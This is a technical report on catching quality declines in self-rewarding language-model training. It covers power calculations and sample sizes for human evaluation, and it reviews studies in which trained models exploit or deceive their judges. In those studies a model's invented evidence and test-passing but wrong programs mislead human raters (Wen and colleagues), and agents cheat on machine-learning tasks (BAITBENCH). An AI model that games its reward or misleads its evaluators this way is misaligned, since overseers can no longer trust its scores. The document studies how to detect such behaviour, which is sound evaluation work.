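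External judges can also expose false gains during training. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini deciding which criteria each response met. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then judged the same responses against the same criteria. The training reward rose sharply, but the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. The share of medical criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three panel members rejected grew from 39 to 65 percent. On a separate health benchmark, the model lost a quarter of its gain after step 200.

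The panel's members also agreed with medical and science experts about as well as human graders agree with one another. They scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives equal weight to both possible verdicts.

However, a judge that ranks 38 existing models correctly can still misjudge a model that training has pushed towards responses that judges overrate. The 38 models differ mostly in ability, which affects almost everything about their responses. Successive iterations of one model may differ mainly in how well they satisfy the training judge, and other judges may share some of that judge's weaknesses.

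Zhou tested this by having other models judge the answers from the mathematics experiment. The pass rates below are percentages of all answers, calculated from the published accuracy and error rates for the same run as before.

| Judge | Accepted before training | Accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 72 | 92 |
| Qwen3-14B (larger, same family) | 65 | 80 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 81 | 93 |
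| Llama-3.1-8B | 54 | 58 |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 50 | 57 |
| *True accuracy* | *21* | *20* |

Scores from every external judge would have shown an improvement that did not exist. The false improvement was much smaller with Llama than with the training judge, so comparing their scores would at least have raised suspicion. The larger Qwen model was less helpful, although it was more than three times the size of the model it was judging.

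Using the external judges for the reward made the problem worse. When Zhou rewarded only answers that judges from all three families accepted, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41 to 73 percent. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which took no part in the reward, rose from 56 to 85 percent. Keeping a judge out of training therefore does not make it independent if the training used other judges with similar weaknesses.

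In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model against one judge. The model could then win about 90 percent of creative-writing comparisons under a stronger outside judge by deceiving that judge rather than by writing well.

A training judge can apply its criteria accurately and still reward worse responses. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with a much more accurate training judge, which removed most of the false credits. When the panel compared the trained model with the original using the written criteria, it preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts, but without the criteria it preferred the original on 78.4 percent. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained about a point for completeness but lost nearly a point for factual correctness and almost three for conciseness.

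The same three models gave opposite answers depending on what the researchers asked them. The second answer is probably closer to what a patient would want, because about 90 percent of the weight in the criteria rewarded including something and less than 9 percent penalised errors or unwanted content. But no person compared the two models' responses. A sample of blind comparisons by doctors could settle which question was the right one to ask, which more model judgments can't do.

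A warning signal that needs no external judge has the same limitation. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how closely a model's ordinary responses resembled those it gave when it could see the scoring criteria. Within each run, this measure correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's scores based on those criteria, and with the weak training judge both peaked at about the same time. In the medical run with the accurate judge, the measure kept improving to the end, so anyone relying on it would have continued training, even though the panel preferred the original model when judging without criteria.

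The best argument for doing without human judges comes from changing how the model judge works. Zhou had the judge first write its own answer, then accept the model's answer only if the two matched. The judge's false-positive rate on answers it had previously accepted wrongly dropped to 1.2 percent. Only telling the judge to recompute the answer left the rate at 71.9 percent, because the model's answer could still influence it. In a related method, the judge solved the problem without seeing the model's answer. Using that method as the reward prevented the inflation in all three runs.

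Having the judge write its own solution first works only if the judge can solve the problem. On the programming tasks, where the judge chose among 16 programs, this reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge but slightly increased it for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge. The method also requires an answer that can be matched against the judge's own. A judge could write its own apology before evaluating another, but a good apology might look nothing like the one it wrote. Zhou leaves open-ended tasks to future work, and people still have to decide which response is better on those tasks. Their verdicts need checking too, since training on human feedback can teach a model to mislead its raters.

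## How many human judgments reveal a decline

People can compare M2 and M3 on only a sample of prompts, and a different sample would give a somewhat different win rate. If M3 is slightly worse, a small sample can easily hide the decline or show an improvement. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. Developers usually aim for 80 percent, which means missing one in five real declines of that size. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest difference that a set of a given size detects at the chosen power.

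### From a vote split to a sample size

Suppose each prompt gets one vote between M2 and M3, with no ties. If the models are equally good, every vote is a coin toss, and over $n$ votes M2's share has a standard error (the typical distance between a sample's result and the true value) of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. If developers call a difference significant only when the share is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50 percent, they will raise a false alarm 5 percent of the time. This is a two-sided test because it can detect improvements as well as declines.

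Now suppose M3 really is worse, and people prefer M2's response in a share $p$ of votes. Results then scatter around $p$ with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}/\sqrt{n}$. For 80 percent of them to land beyond the threshold, $p$ has to lie 0.842 of these standard errors past it:

$$p - 0.5 = \frac{1.96 \times 0.5}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Solving for $n$ gives the number of votes:

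$$n = \frac{\big(1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.842\sqrt{p(1-p)}\big)^2}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

Detecting a 70:30 split takes about 47 votes, 60:40 about 194, 55:45 about 783 and 52:48 about 4,900. For close splits the numerator is almost exactly 1.96, so the number of votes needed is roughly 2 divided by the square of the margin, $p - 0.5$. Halving the margin quadruples the votes. Lee (2026) uses the same approximation in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* for 90 percent power, with 2.63 in place of 2. Reducing missed declines from one in five to one in ten therefore takes about a third more votes.

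With 50 votes, the size of the 2024 human evaluation, the minimum detectable effect is a split of about 69:31. A 60 percent win rate on 50 prompts has a 95 percent interval of about ±14 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 74 percent. In an exact test on 50 votes, at least 33 must go the same way for the result to be significant. The test would detect a 60:40 decline about a quarter of the time and a 55:45 decline about 8 percent of the time.

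Small sets also exaggerate the declines they detect. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two systems, one of which 65 percent of people prefer. A sample of 100 people detects the difference more than 80 percent of the time, and a sample of 25 only about 30 percent. With 25 people, at least 18 must agree for the result to be significant, so every significant result in favour of the better system puts its support at 72 percent or more, although the true figure is 65 percent. A developer who finds a significant loss on 50 prompts should therefore expect a smaller loss when repeating the comparison.

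### How ties add to the number of prompts

The formula counts only decided votes, so if a share $t$ of comparisons ends in a tie, developers need $n/(1-t)$ prompts to get $n$ decided votes. In the 2024 experiment, GPT-4 judged about 40 percent of the comparisons between M3 and M2 to be ties. At that rate, 194 decided votes require about 322 prompts.

People declare ties less often than that, but they do so more often when the models are close. Lee found a median tie rate of 11.4 percent across well-sampled pairs of models on Chatbot Arena, and 21.1 percent among pairs whose split was within 10 points of even. At the higher rate, detecting a 55:45 split takes about 990 prompts instead of 783.

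If a win rate counts ties as half a win, putting it into the formula overestimates the number of prompts needed. With 20 percent ties, a 60:40 split of the decided votes means 48 wins, 20 ties and 32 losses for the better model, which is a win rate of 58 percent. Putting 58 percent into the formula gives 305 prompts, but only 243 are needed. The formula assumes that every result is 0 or 1, and results vary less when some are ties scored as one half. Developers can avoid the mistake by converting the win rate back to a split of decided votes before they use the formula.

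### More prompts or more votes per prompt

Two sources of chance affect a win rate. Developers happened to draw these prompts, and these raters happened to vote on them. Let $q$ be the share of all possible raters who would prefer the new response on a given prompt. Some prompts have a $q$ near 1 and others near 0, and the variance of $q$ across prompts is $V_{\text{prompts}}$. On any one prompt, votes vary with variance $q(1-q)$, and the average of this over prompts is $V_{\text{votes}}$. With $n$ prompts and $k$ votes on each, cast by different people,

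$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{V_{\text{prompts}}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{votes}}}{nk}$$

Increasing $n$ shrinks both parts, while increasing $k$ shrinks only the part that comes from votes. Once that part is small, collecting more votes on the same prompts achieves almost nothing.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case where $q$ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, which makes $V_{\text{prompts}}$ 1/12 and $V_{\text{votes}}$ 1/6. The case concerns repeated answers from a model to a test question, but the algebra is the same for repeated votes on a prompt. Going from one vote to two cuts the variance by a third, four votes cut it by half, and six by five ninths. No number of votes can cut it by more than two thirds. Under the same assumption, 600 votes can buy very different levels of precision:

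| Prompts | Votes on each | Standard error (points) | Minimum detectable effect (points from an even split) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| 300 | 2 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| 200 | 3 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| 120 | 5 | 3.1 | 8.7 |
| 60 | 10 | 4.1 | 11.4 |

Even with unlimited votes, 200 prompts would only match the precision of 600 prompts with one vote each.

Reducing several votes to a majority discards some of their information. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer the older response on every prompt, so that differences between prompts add no variance and extra votes per prompt are as useful as possible. A majority of three then prefers the older response on 64.8 percent of prompts, and detecting that takes 88 prompts, or 264 votes. Single votes on 194 prompts would detect the same decline, as would averaging three votes on each of 65 prompts.

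The more raters disagree, the more it helps to collect extra votes on the same prompt. Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022), in *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, found that differences between translations accounted for 23, 10 and 53 percent of the variance in human scores in three machine translation datasets. Annotator noise accounted for the rest. With annotators that noisy, a second or third vote is still worth having when good prompts are scarce, but when prompts are plentiful it is better to use the next vote on a new one.

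The formula leaves out each rater's general lean toward one model. One person may like the later model's style on nearly every prompt, and adding prompts will not average that out. Suppose leans vary between people with a standard deviation of 5 points. If three people do all the voting, as in the 2024 evaluation, their leans alone leave a standard error of 2.9 points. Thirty people would bring it down to 0.9. Lee calculates that detecting a 5-point margin at 90 percent power takes 1,051 votes if they are independent. That rises to 1,174 if every pair of votes has a correlation of 0.0001, and at a correlation of 0.001 no number of votes is enough.

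This helps explain why Card and colleagues recommend more raters per item. They simulated experiments in which raters score responses, with realistic variation among both raters and items. With 100 items and low variance, they needed ten or more raters per item to detect a difference of 5 percent of the scale. Adding raters per item also increased the total number of votes, so the recommendation does not conflict with spreading a fixed number of votes over more prompts.

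Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, collected over 120,000 comparisons of seven text-to-speech systems for Indian languages, then checked how small a subset would have produced nearly the same ranking. For five or seven systems, it took 100 to 200 raters and, with 200 raters, about 1,000 sentences. For three systems, about 500 sentences were enough. The ranking stabilized with much less data than the scores did, so a set that ranks several models reliably may still be too small to detect a slight decline between two of them.

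The responses are also a sample, because a model writes something different each time. If several raters judge the same prompt, developers can show each rater a newly generated pair, so that one unrepresentative response does not affect several votes.

### Standard errors for grouped and paired results

When a set has several votes per prompt, treating all of them as independent makes the result look more precise than it is. Under Miller's assumption, three votes on each of 100 prompts have a standard error of 3.7 points, but the simple formula for 300 independent votes gives 2.9. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which allows for results that belong together, such as all the votes on one prompt. For each of these groups, or clusters, developers subtract the overall average from every result and add up the differences. If $D_c$ is the total for cluster $c$ and $n$ is the number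 of results in the whole set, then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}$$

The clustered standard error is larger than the simple one when votes on the same prompt tend to fall on the same side of the average, because their differences from the average add up instead of cancelling. The two are close when votes within a prompt are unrelated. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, while the simple formula gave 0.44.

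Another correction usually works in the developer's favour. When two models answer the same prompts, both tend to do well on the easy ones and badly on the hard ones, so the difference between them varies less than their separate scores would suggest. If $r$ is the correlation between their scores across prompts,

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

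Developers can get the same answer by subtracting one model's score from the other's on each prompt and taking the standard error of the differences. If the differences are also clustered, they apply the clustered formula to them.

In the 2024 evaluation, the human win rates were 68 percent for M2 and 74 percent for M3. These rates may be correlated because both models faced the same baseline on the same 50 prompts. Counting ties as half a win, the standard errors are 5.6 and 5.5 points. With no correlation, the 95 percent interval for the 6-point gain is −9 to +21. With a correlation of 0.5, it is −5 to +17. The published totals don't give the correlation, but M3 could have been slightly worse than M2 in either case.

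Pairing also reduces the number of judgments needed with rating scales. Suppose ratings on the 0 to 5 scale have a standard deviation of 1.2 and the two models' ratings correlate at 0.5. Detecting a fall of 0.3 in the mean rating then takes about 126 prompts if both models answer the same ones, and about 252 prompts per model if they answer different ones.

For tests that score each question between 0 and 1, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions, and suggests at least 1,000 for new tests. The calculation uses a variance of 1/9 for the differences, but the correlation of 0.5 that Miller assumes gives 1/12, which lowers the number to about 727. The advice is still sensible because real scores are often noisier than those in the example.

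### Whether the meta-rewarding judge really got worse

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the judge's agreement with human rankings fell by 3.68 points between rounds 2 and 4, from 66.64 to 62.96 percent. The test set had 190 prompts with about three ranked responses each, which gives roughly 600 pairs.

If each pair is scored as right or wrong, agreement is near 65 percent, and all 600 pairs are independent, each agreement figure has a standard error of 1.9 points. The pairs are not fully independent, because a judge that overrates one response can get both of its pairs wrong. In the extreme case, all the pairs from a prompt are right or wrong together, which leaves only 190 independent results and raises the standard error to 3.5 points. The two judges also scored the same pairs, and their errors should correlate because one judge was developed from the other. The table gives the interval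 for the change under different assumptions.

| Independent results | Correlation between the two judges | Standard error of the change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 2.8 | −9.1 to +1.7 |
| 600 | 0.5 | 1.9 | −7.5 to +0.1 |
| 600 | 0.7 | 1.5 | −6.6 to −0.7 |
| 190 | 0 | 4.9 | −13.3 to +5.9 |
| 190 | 0.5 | 3.5 | −10.5 to +3.1 |
| 190 | 0.7 | 2.7 | −8.9 to +1.6 |

Only one of the six intervals excludes zero, and it is calculated assuming both a high correlation and fully independent pairs, so the fall cannot be distinguished from noise on these figures. Round 2 had the highest result of the four rounds, probably helped by luck, so the true fall is likely smaller than 3.68 points. Anyone with the per-prompt results could calculate the paired, clustered standard error directly instead of assuming a correlation.

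The researchers would have needed about 420 to 1,320 prompts, depending on how independent the pairs are, to detect a fall of this size with 80 percent power at a correlation of 0.5. If Yuan and colleagues' set also had about 190 prompts, the 3-point rise in agreement they reported from M1 to M3 is no easier to distinguish from noise.

### How large human evaluations usually are

Card and colleagues collected 117 comparisons from 41 papers at a 2019 language processing conference that used human ratings to compare a new model with the best existing one. In 69 percent of the comparisons, people rated 100 items or fewer, and only 18 percent used more than 200. The most common design, three raters and 100 items, was underpowered in their simulations unless the true difference was at least a fifth of the scale. On the 0 to 5 scale, that is one point, more than three times the 0.3 fall in the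 example above.

In *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022), people checked which facts from a reference summary appeared in the summaries that 12 systems wrote of 500 news articles. The researchers then drew samples of different sizes and measured how often the difference between two systems was significant. They grouped pairs of systems by their difference in ROUGE-1 recall, an automatic score based on the share of the reference's words that a summary contains. For systems 1 to 2 points apart, power was about 0.20 with 100 articles and about 0.50 with 500. Sets of 50 to 100 articles, which the researchers say are typical, reached 0.80 only when the systems were more than 5 points apart. By the formulas above, raising power from 0.50 to 0.80 takes twice as many items, so systems 1 to 2 points apart would have needed about 1,000 articles.

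These numbers don't carry over directly to votes on a chatbot's responses, because the automatic score stands in for the true difference here and the raters were checking facts instead of choosing a favourite. Lee found that among 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decided votes on Chatbot Arena, the median margin was 32 points, which 26 votes would detect with 90 percent power. But the closest tenth of the pairs had margins of about 8 points or less and needed roughly 400 votes or more. Margins were smaller on a site where people compare working programs. There, 27 of 66 pairs were within 10 points of even, and half of those 27 needed more than about 1,360 votes.

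Early iterations of a self-rewarding run can differ widely in quality. In 2024, GPT-4 preferred M3 to M2 nearly four to one, excluding ties. But a developer who wants to catch a decline early is looking for a small margin, like those between Lee's closest pairs.

Lee suggests estimating the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 decided votes, then calculating how many votes are needed. In one worked example, a pilot of 50 votes shows a 56 percent win rate, and the formula gives 731 votes. A plan based on this estimate is fragile, because 50 votes leave an interval from 42 to 70 percent. If the true rate were 70 percent, 66 votes would be enough, but the interval also includes an even split, where there is no difference to detect. Card and colleagues instead recommend computing power for a range of plausible differences. To check for degradation, developers should choose the smallest decline they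 would act on and make the set large enough to detect it.

The choice of prompts also affects how many judgments are needed. Lee found that for the same pairs of models, preferences varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts on Chatbot Arena, where users write their own, as on MT-Bench, a small set of prepared questions. Prepared questions can therefore reveal a difference with fewer votes, but not a decline on kinds of prompts they leave out. Lee also tried collecting a few votes on every prompt type and the rest on the types where the models differed most. On 15 pairs from MT-Bench, this raised the average power only from 6.7 to 8.1 percent, and on Chatbot Arena it did not help on average. This method works when the difference is concentrated in a few prompt types, as may happen if training has damaged one skill, but developers would rarely know that in advance.

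### Checking after every iteration

If developers run an independent 5 percent test on each of five new models in a run and none is worse, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^5$, or 23 percent. The chance is usually lower, but still above 5 percent, when the tests share prompts or compare every model with M1, because their errors are then correlated.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent significance level by the number of tests. With five tests, each has to be significant at 1 percent, and the 1.96 in the sample-size formula becomes 2.576. This raises the number of votes needed by about half, from 194 to 290 for a 60:40 split and from 783 to 1,165 for 55:45. The correction works whether or not the tests are correlated.

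Developers can also keep the 5 percent test and repeat any significant comparison with fresh prompts and votes, acting only if both results are significant. Over five independent checks, this lowers the chance of a false alarm to about 1 percent, and it requires extra votes only when the first result is significant. But a real decline has to be detected twice. If each comparison has 80 percent power, both will detect it only 64 percent of the time, so the comparisons need to be larger.

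Checking the votes as they come in causes the same problem within a single comparison. A developer who tests after every batch and stops at the first significant result will get false alarms far more than 5 percent of the time. A sequential test corrects for this by fixing the number of looks in advance and using a stricter threshold at each. Wei and colleagues use the Pocock correction, which for three looks sets the threshold at p < 0.0221 each time to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5 percent.

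For a 60:40 split, the largest number of votes this can require is about 228, or 17 percent more than the 194 for a single test. Collected in three batches of 76, the votes would lead to these stopping points:

| Decided votes so far | Stop if one model has at least | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 76 | 48 | 63% |
| 152 | 91 | 60% |
| 228 | 132 | 58% |

A large decline usually shows up in the first or second batch, so the remaining batches aren't needed. Wei and colleagues tested the method by resampling human scores from 4,004 comparisons of translation systems. Testing in batches took an average of 990 judgments to match the power of a fixed 1,200, or 18 percent fewer. They also tried giving up on a comparison whenever p was above 0.5 at an interim test, since some small differences may not be worth detecting. This made the best use of a limited number of judgments spread over many pairs of systems,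 but it reduced power for small differences. Giving up early is risky when checking for degradation, because the developer would treat a lack of evidence of decline as a reason to continue training.

### Ruling out a decline

A non-significant result does not show that the new model is as good as the old one. If judges prefer the old model 60:40, a test with 50 votes will give a non-significant result about three times out of four. A developer deciding whether to continue training usually wants to know whether the new model could be much worse, and can check this with a non-inferiority test. Drug trials use this test to show that a new treatment is not worse than the existing one by more than a set margin.

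Suppose developers decide that they can accept a decline of up to 5 points, so the new model's true win rate against the old one must be above 45 percent. The test starts from the assumption that the new model is worse than that, and the votes have to disprove it. It passes if the whole 95 percent interval lies above 45 percent. Four invented results show how this differs from the usual test:

| Decided votes | New model's win rate | 95% interval | Significant decline? | Decline of more than 5 points ruled out? |
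|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49% | 39 to 59 | no | no |
| 800 | 49% | 45.5 to 52.5 | no | yes |
| 800 | 43% | 39.6 to 46.4 | yes | no |
| 3,000 | 48% | 46.2 to 49.8 | yes | yes |

If the new model wins 49 percent of the votes, the usual test finds no significant decline with either 100 or 800 votes, but only the larger set gives a reason to continue. If it wins 48 percent of 3,000 votes, it is almost certainly a little worse, but by less than the developers said they could accept.

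If the true win rate lies a distance $d$ above the limit, the test needs about $1.96/d^2$ votes for 80 percent power. When the models are equal, $d$ is 0.05 and the test needs about 785 votes, almost the same as for detecting a 55:45 decline. If the new model is slightly better, with a true win rate of 52 percent, about 400 votes are enough. If it is slightly worse but still acceptable, at 48 percent, the number rises to about 2,180.

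Developers have to set the margin before they see any votes, or they can choose one that fits the result. They should test each new model against M1 as well as the previous model. Suppose each new model wins 48 percent of votes against the one before it. With enough votes, every round would pass, but after four rounds the latest model would win only about 42 percent against M1, if win rates combine across rounds as Elo ratings assume.

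### From a decline to a number of labels

The table below gives the set size needed to detect a decline, using the sample-size formula and a two-sided test. It assumes one vote per prompt, prompts drawn at random, and enough different raters that no one person's bias matters much. The columns that count prompts allow for 20 percent ties. The last column gives the number needed for each check when a developer checks five iterations and applies the Bonferroni correction.

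| Decided votes, old model to new | Decided votes, 80% power | Decided votes, 90% power | Prompts for one check, 80% power | Prompts for each of five checks, 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70:30 | 47 | 62 | 59 | 89 |
| 65:35 | 85 | 113 | 107 | 159 |
| 60:40 | 194 | 259 | 243 | 363 |
| 55:45 | 783 | 1,047 | 979 | 1,456 |
| 52:48 | about 4,900 | about 6,600 | about 6,100 | about 9,100 |

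## Choosing prompts and raters, and reusing the set

The sample sizes above are enough only if the prompts are a random draw from what users will ask and raters can tell which response is better. A larger set does not help if either condition fails.

### Average quality and weak spots

To estimate a model's average quality, developers draw prompts at random from the requests they expect, for example from a log of real conversations. Each type of request then appears about as often as users make it. Rare types get few prompts, and a decline in one of them can disappear in the average. These invented results compare M3 with M2:

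| Type of request | Share of use | M3's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 10% | 35% |
| Factual questions | 20% | 50% |
| Long answers | 20% | 60% |
| Everything else | 50% | 54% |
| All | 100% | 52.5% |

M3 wins slightly more than half the votes overall, although it has become much worse at mathematics. In a random sample of 240 votes, only about 24 would be on mathematics prompts, and a 35 percent win rate on 24 votes has a 95 percent interval of about 16 to 54 percent. Detecting a 65:35 split takes 85 votes, so a random sample would need about 850 votes to include enough on mathematics.

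Dividing the prompts into groups, called strata, and drawing a fixed number from each requires fewer votes. A total of 340 votes, 85 in each of the four strata, is enough to detect a decline of this size in any of them. Testing four strata raises the chance of a false alarm, and using the Bonferroni correction to account for this raises the requirement to about 121 votes per stratum, or 484 in all.

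A stratified set still gives the average if developers weight each stratum by its share of use:

$$\text{overall win rate} = \sum_s w_s\, p_s$$

Here $w_s$ is the stratum's share of use and $p_s$ is the win rate within it. Without the weights, the average would be 49.75 percent instead of 52.5, because mathematics would count for a quarter of the total instead of a tenth. Stratifying also reduces precision somewhat, so the 340 votes estimate the average about as well as 250 random votes would.

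The strata should cover requests on which judges are likely to reward the wrong thing. These include mathematics, because Zhou's training judge accepted most wrong solutions, and factual claims, because a model tends to mark a false claim correct if it would make that claim itself. They also include long answers, because many judges favour length. This list is inferred from judges' known errors, not from measurements of where self-rewarding runs decline, so developers still need the random sample to catch problems they didn't predict.

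Results vary between types of material. In Anand and colleagues' comparison of speech systems, one system ranked fifth of seven overall but first on a category of stress-test sentences.

Lee proves that when the difference between two models is spread thinly over all prompt types, no way of dividing the votes does substantially better than dividing them in proportion to each type's share of use. Lee's screening method helps only when the difference is concentrated. With ten types, it collects at least 23 votes on each, then assigns the rest to the one to three types with the largest differences. These results concern detecting whether two models differ at all, but a developer who would stop a run because of drift in mathematics alone needs enough votes on mathematics prompts, regardless of the results for other types.

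### Sampling where judges disagree

Developers can find a judge's mistakes quickly by asking people to label cases where two model judges disagree, since at least one judge must be wrong. But these cases don't show how often either judge is wrong overall.

Suppose the training judge and an external judge vote on 1,000 pairs of responses, with no ties. People then label 100 random pairs on which the judges agree and 100 on which they disagree:

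| | All pairs | Pairs labelled | Training judge right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges agree | 800 | 100 | 88 |
| Judges disagree | 200 | 100 | 45 |

The training judge is right on 133 of the 200 labelled pairs, or 66.5 percent. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the full 1,000 pairs gives 0.8 × 88 + 0.2 × 45, or 79.4 percent, which is the better estimate of its accuracy on the full set.

The weighting works only if people also label some pairs on which the judges agree. By these figures, the training judge is wrong on about 96 of the agreed pairs and 110 of the disputed ones. A developer who checked only the disputed pairs would miss almost half of the training judge's mistakes, and the external judge makes those same mistakes.

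In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents cheat on machine-learning tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged 1,258 runs and agreed on 93.6 percent. The researchers also collected 31 blind human annotations, concentrating on difficult cases, especially those where the two judges disagreed. After they dropped unclear labels, each judge matched the human label in 19 of 25 cases, or 76 percent. They describe this result as a targeted audit, not an unbiased estimate of the judges' accuracy.

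Their counts also show why agreed cases need checking. The two judges agreed in 23 annotated cases, and in five of those the human label contradicted both. These cases are too few, and were chosen for difficulty, so they can't give a general rate of shared errors. But unless the human labels were mistaken, two judges from different companies were both wrong in those five cases, and a search for disagreements would have missed them.

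### Choosing and instructing raters

Raters need to know a subject well enough to notice errors, and a short test is a better guide to this than applicants' own claims. Anand and colleagues first asked candidates to pick the better of a clean recording and a clearly degraded one. Those who passed then had to justify their choices using the study's criteria. For text, developers could use pairs in which one response contains a planted error.

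Researchers sometimes exclude long responses to limit reading time. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), a study of reasoning errors in which native speakers of eleven languages judged 179 responses, set a maximum number of characters for this reason. The limit removed more responses from the wordiest model than from any other. In a self-rewarding run, the same limit would remove more of M3's responses than M1's, probably including many of the padded ones. Giving raters more time for long responses avoids this.

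Written criteria tell raters what counts as better, such as whether accuracy matters more than style. They can also make raters come up with a reason first and then vote to fit it. Anand and colleagues therefore collected each rater's overall preference first and locked it before showing the six criteria. A statistical model predicted the overall vote from the ratings on those criteria with 86.1 percent accuracy in languages it had not trained on.

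Skipped words and unintended sounds had little influence on these predictions, because most of the systems already avoided them. Accuracy could look equally unimportant in the early rounds of a self-rewarding run if M1 and M2 are both usually accurate. Developers should still collect accuracy ratings, so that they notice if a later model becomes less accurate.

Raters in the same speech study could choose between two kinds of tie, "both good" and "both bad". If M2 and M3 have both learned to make the same false claim, a "both bad" vote records the problem, which an ordinary tie would hide. Lee leaves ties out of the analysis and calls this a best case, since including them can only make a difference harder to detect.

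To measure how consistently raters vote, developers can have two people judge the same items and calculate Cohen's kappa, which corrects their agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two voted independently, each keeping their own overall rate of choosing each option. On one task in *BAITBENCH*, the model judges agreed on 86.4 percent of runs. Both judged most runs free of cheating, so they would have agreed on about 72 percent by chance, and kappa was 0.52. Two people who each vote for M3 half the time would reach nearly the same kappa with 76 percent agreement, so raw agreement can't be compared between tasks with different vote splits.

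Raters can also agree for different reasons. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, raters agreed on whether a final answer was correct but not on how the reasoning had failed. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), in which people evaluated chatbot answers over three rounds, reports that evaluators gave different explanations even when their scores were unanimous. Asking raters for a one-sentence reason with each vote lets developers see whether M3 is winning because of its accuracy or its tone.

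### Detecting changes in the raters

Raters may tire, learn, or grow used to the style of later models. Developers can detect this by having raters judge old pairs again, because the responses in them have not changed.

Suppose raters judge the same 100 pairs of M1 and M2 responses in January and again in April, with no ties. M2 wins 60 votes in January and 49 in April. 25 votes changed, 18 from M2 to M1 and 7 from M1 to M2. If the raters were merely inconsistent, changes in each direction would be about equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 7 would occur only about 4 percent of the time. Their standards have therefore probably shifted. This calculation is called McNemar's test.

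The gap between sessions should be long enough for raters to forget their earlier votes. Using new raters avoids this problem, but then the result mixes a change in standards with differences between raters.

### When raters approve wrong answers

Even careful raters can fail if the model learns to make errors that people don't notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback instead of self-rewarding training, and compared people's verdicts on each model before and after that training.

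The reading task used questions from the QuALITY dataset. Each question concerned a passage of about 5,000 tokens and had two possible answers, and the model picked one and argued for it. The researchers trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters against two reward models, one built from people's evaluations of such arguments and the other from Chatbot Arena votes.

In the programming task, a Deepseek-Coder model wrote programs to solve problems from the APPS benchmark. A program was correct if it passed all of the problem's unit tests, which check its output on particular inputs. Each problem had 34 tests on average. The researchers did not have enough human evaluations to train a reward model. In a pilot, their evaluators had usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

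The raters were 35 experienced readers, all native English speakers, and 10 student programmers who knew Python. A trial phase had removed 10 of the 45 readers first hired, including some who blindly accepted the model's arguments, and 10 of the 20 programmers. The readers had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them. The programmers had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. For each task, they judged both models' responses to 250 questions without knowing which model had written each response, and nobody judged the same question twice.

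People approved the trained models' responses more often, although the models were barely more accurate, if at all.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong responses approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, evaluations of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
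| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column is the raters' false-positive rate, calculated on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. It rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY with the reward built from evaluations of arguments, and by 18.3 points on APPS. With that QuALITY reward, raters were wrong more than half the time after training.

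Between 71 and 90 percent of raters, depending on the setup, made more errors on the trained model, so a few gullible raters can't explain the result. The raters didn't put in less effort on the trained model either. Readers used the full three minutes for both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds compared with 540.

Training had changed the kind of mistake the model made. Before training, its arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent, and people found their invented evidence more convincing. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read but often passed every test a rater wrote. One program passed all four of a rater's tests, and the rater was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests.

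A developer relying on these raters would have recorded an improvement in all three cases. Adding more prompts would only have made the false result look more certain, because the raters tended to err in the same direction. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose, and the false-positive rate increased much less.

### The dispute over how the models were trained

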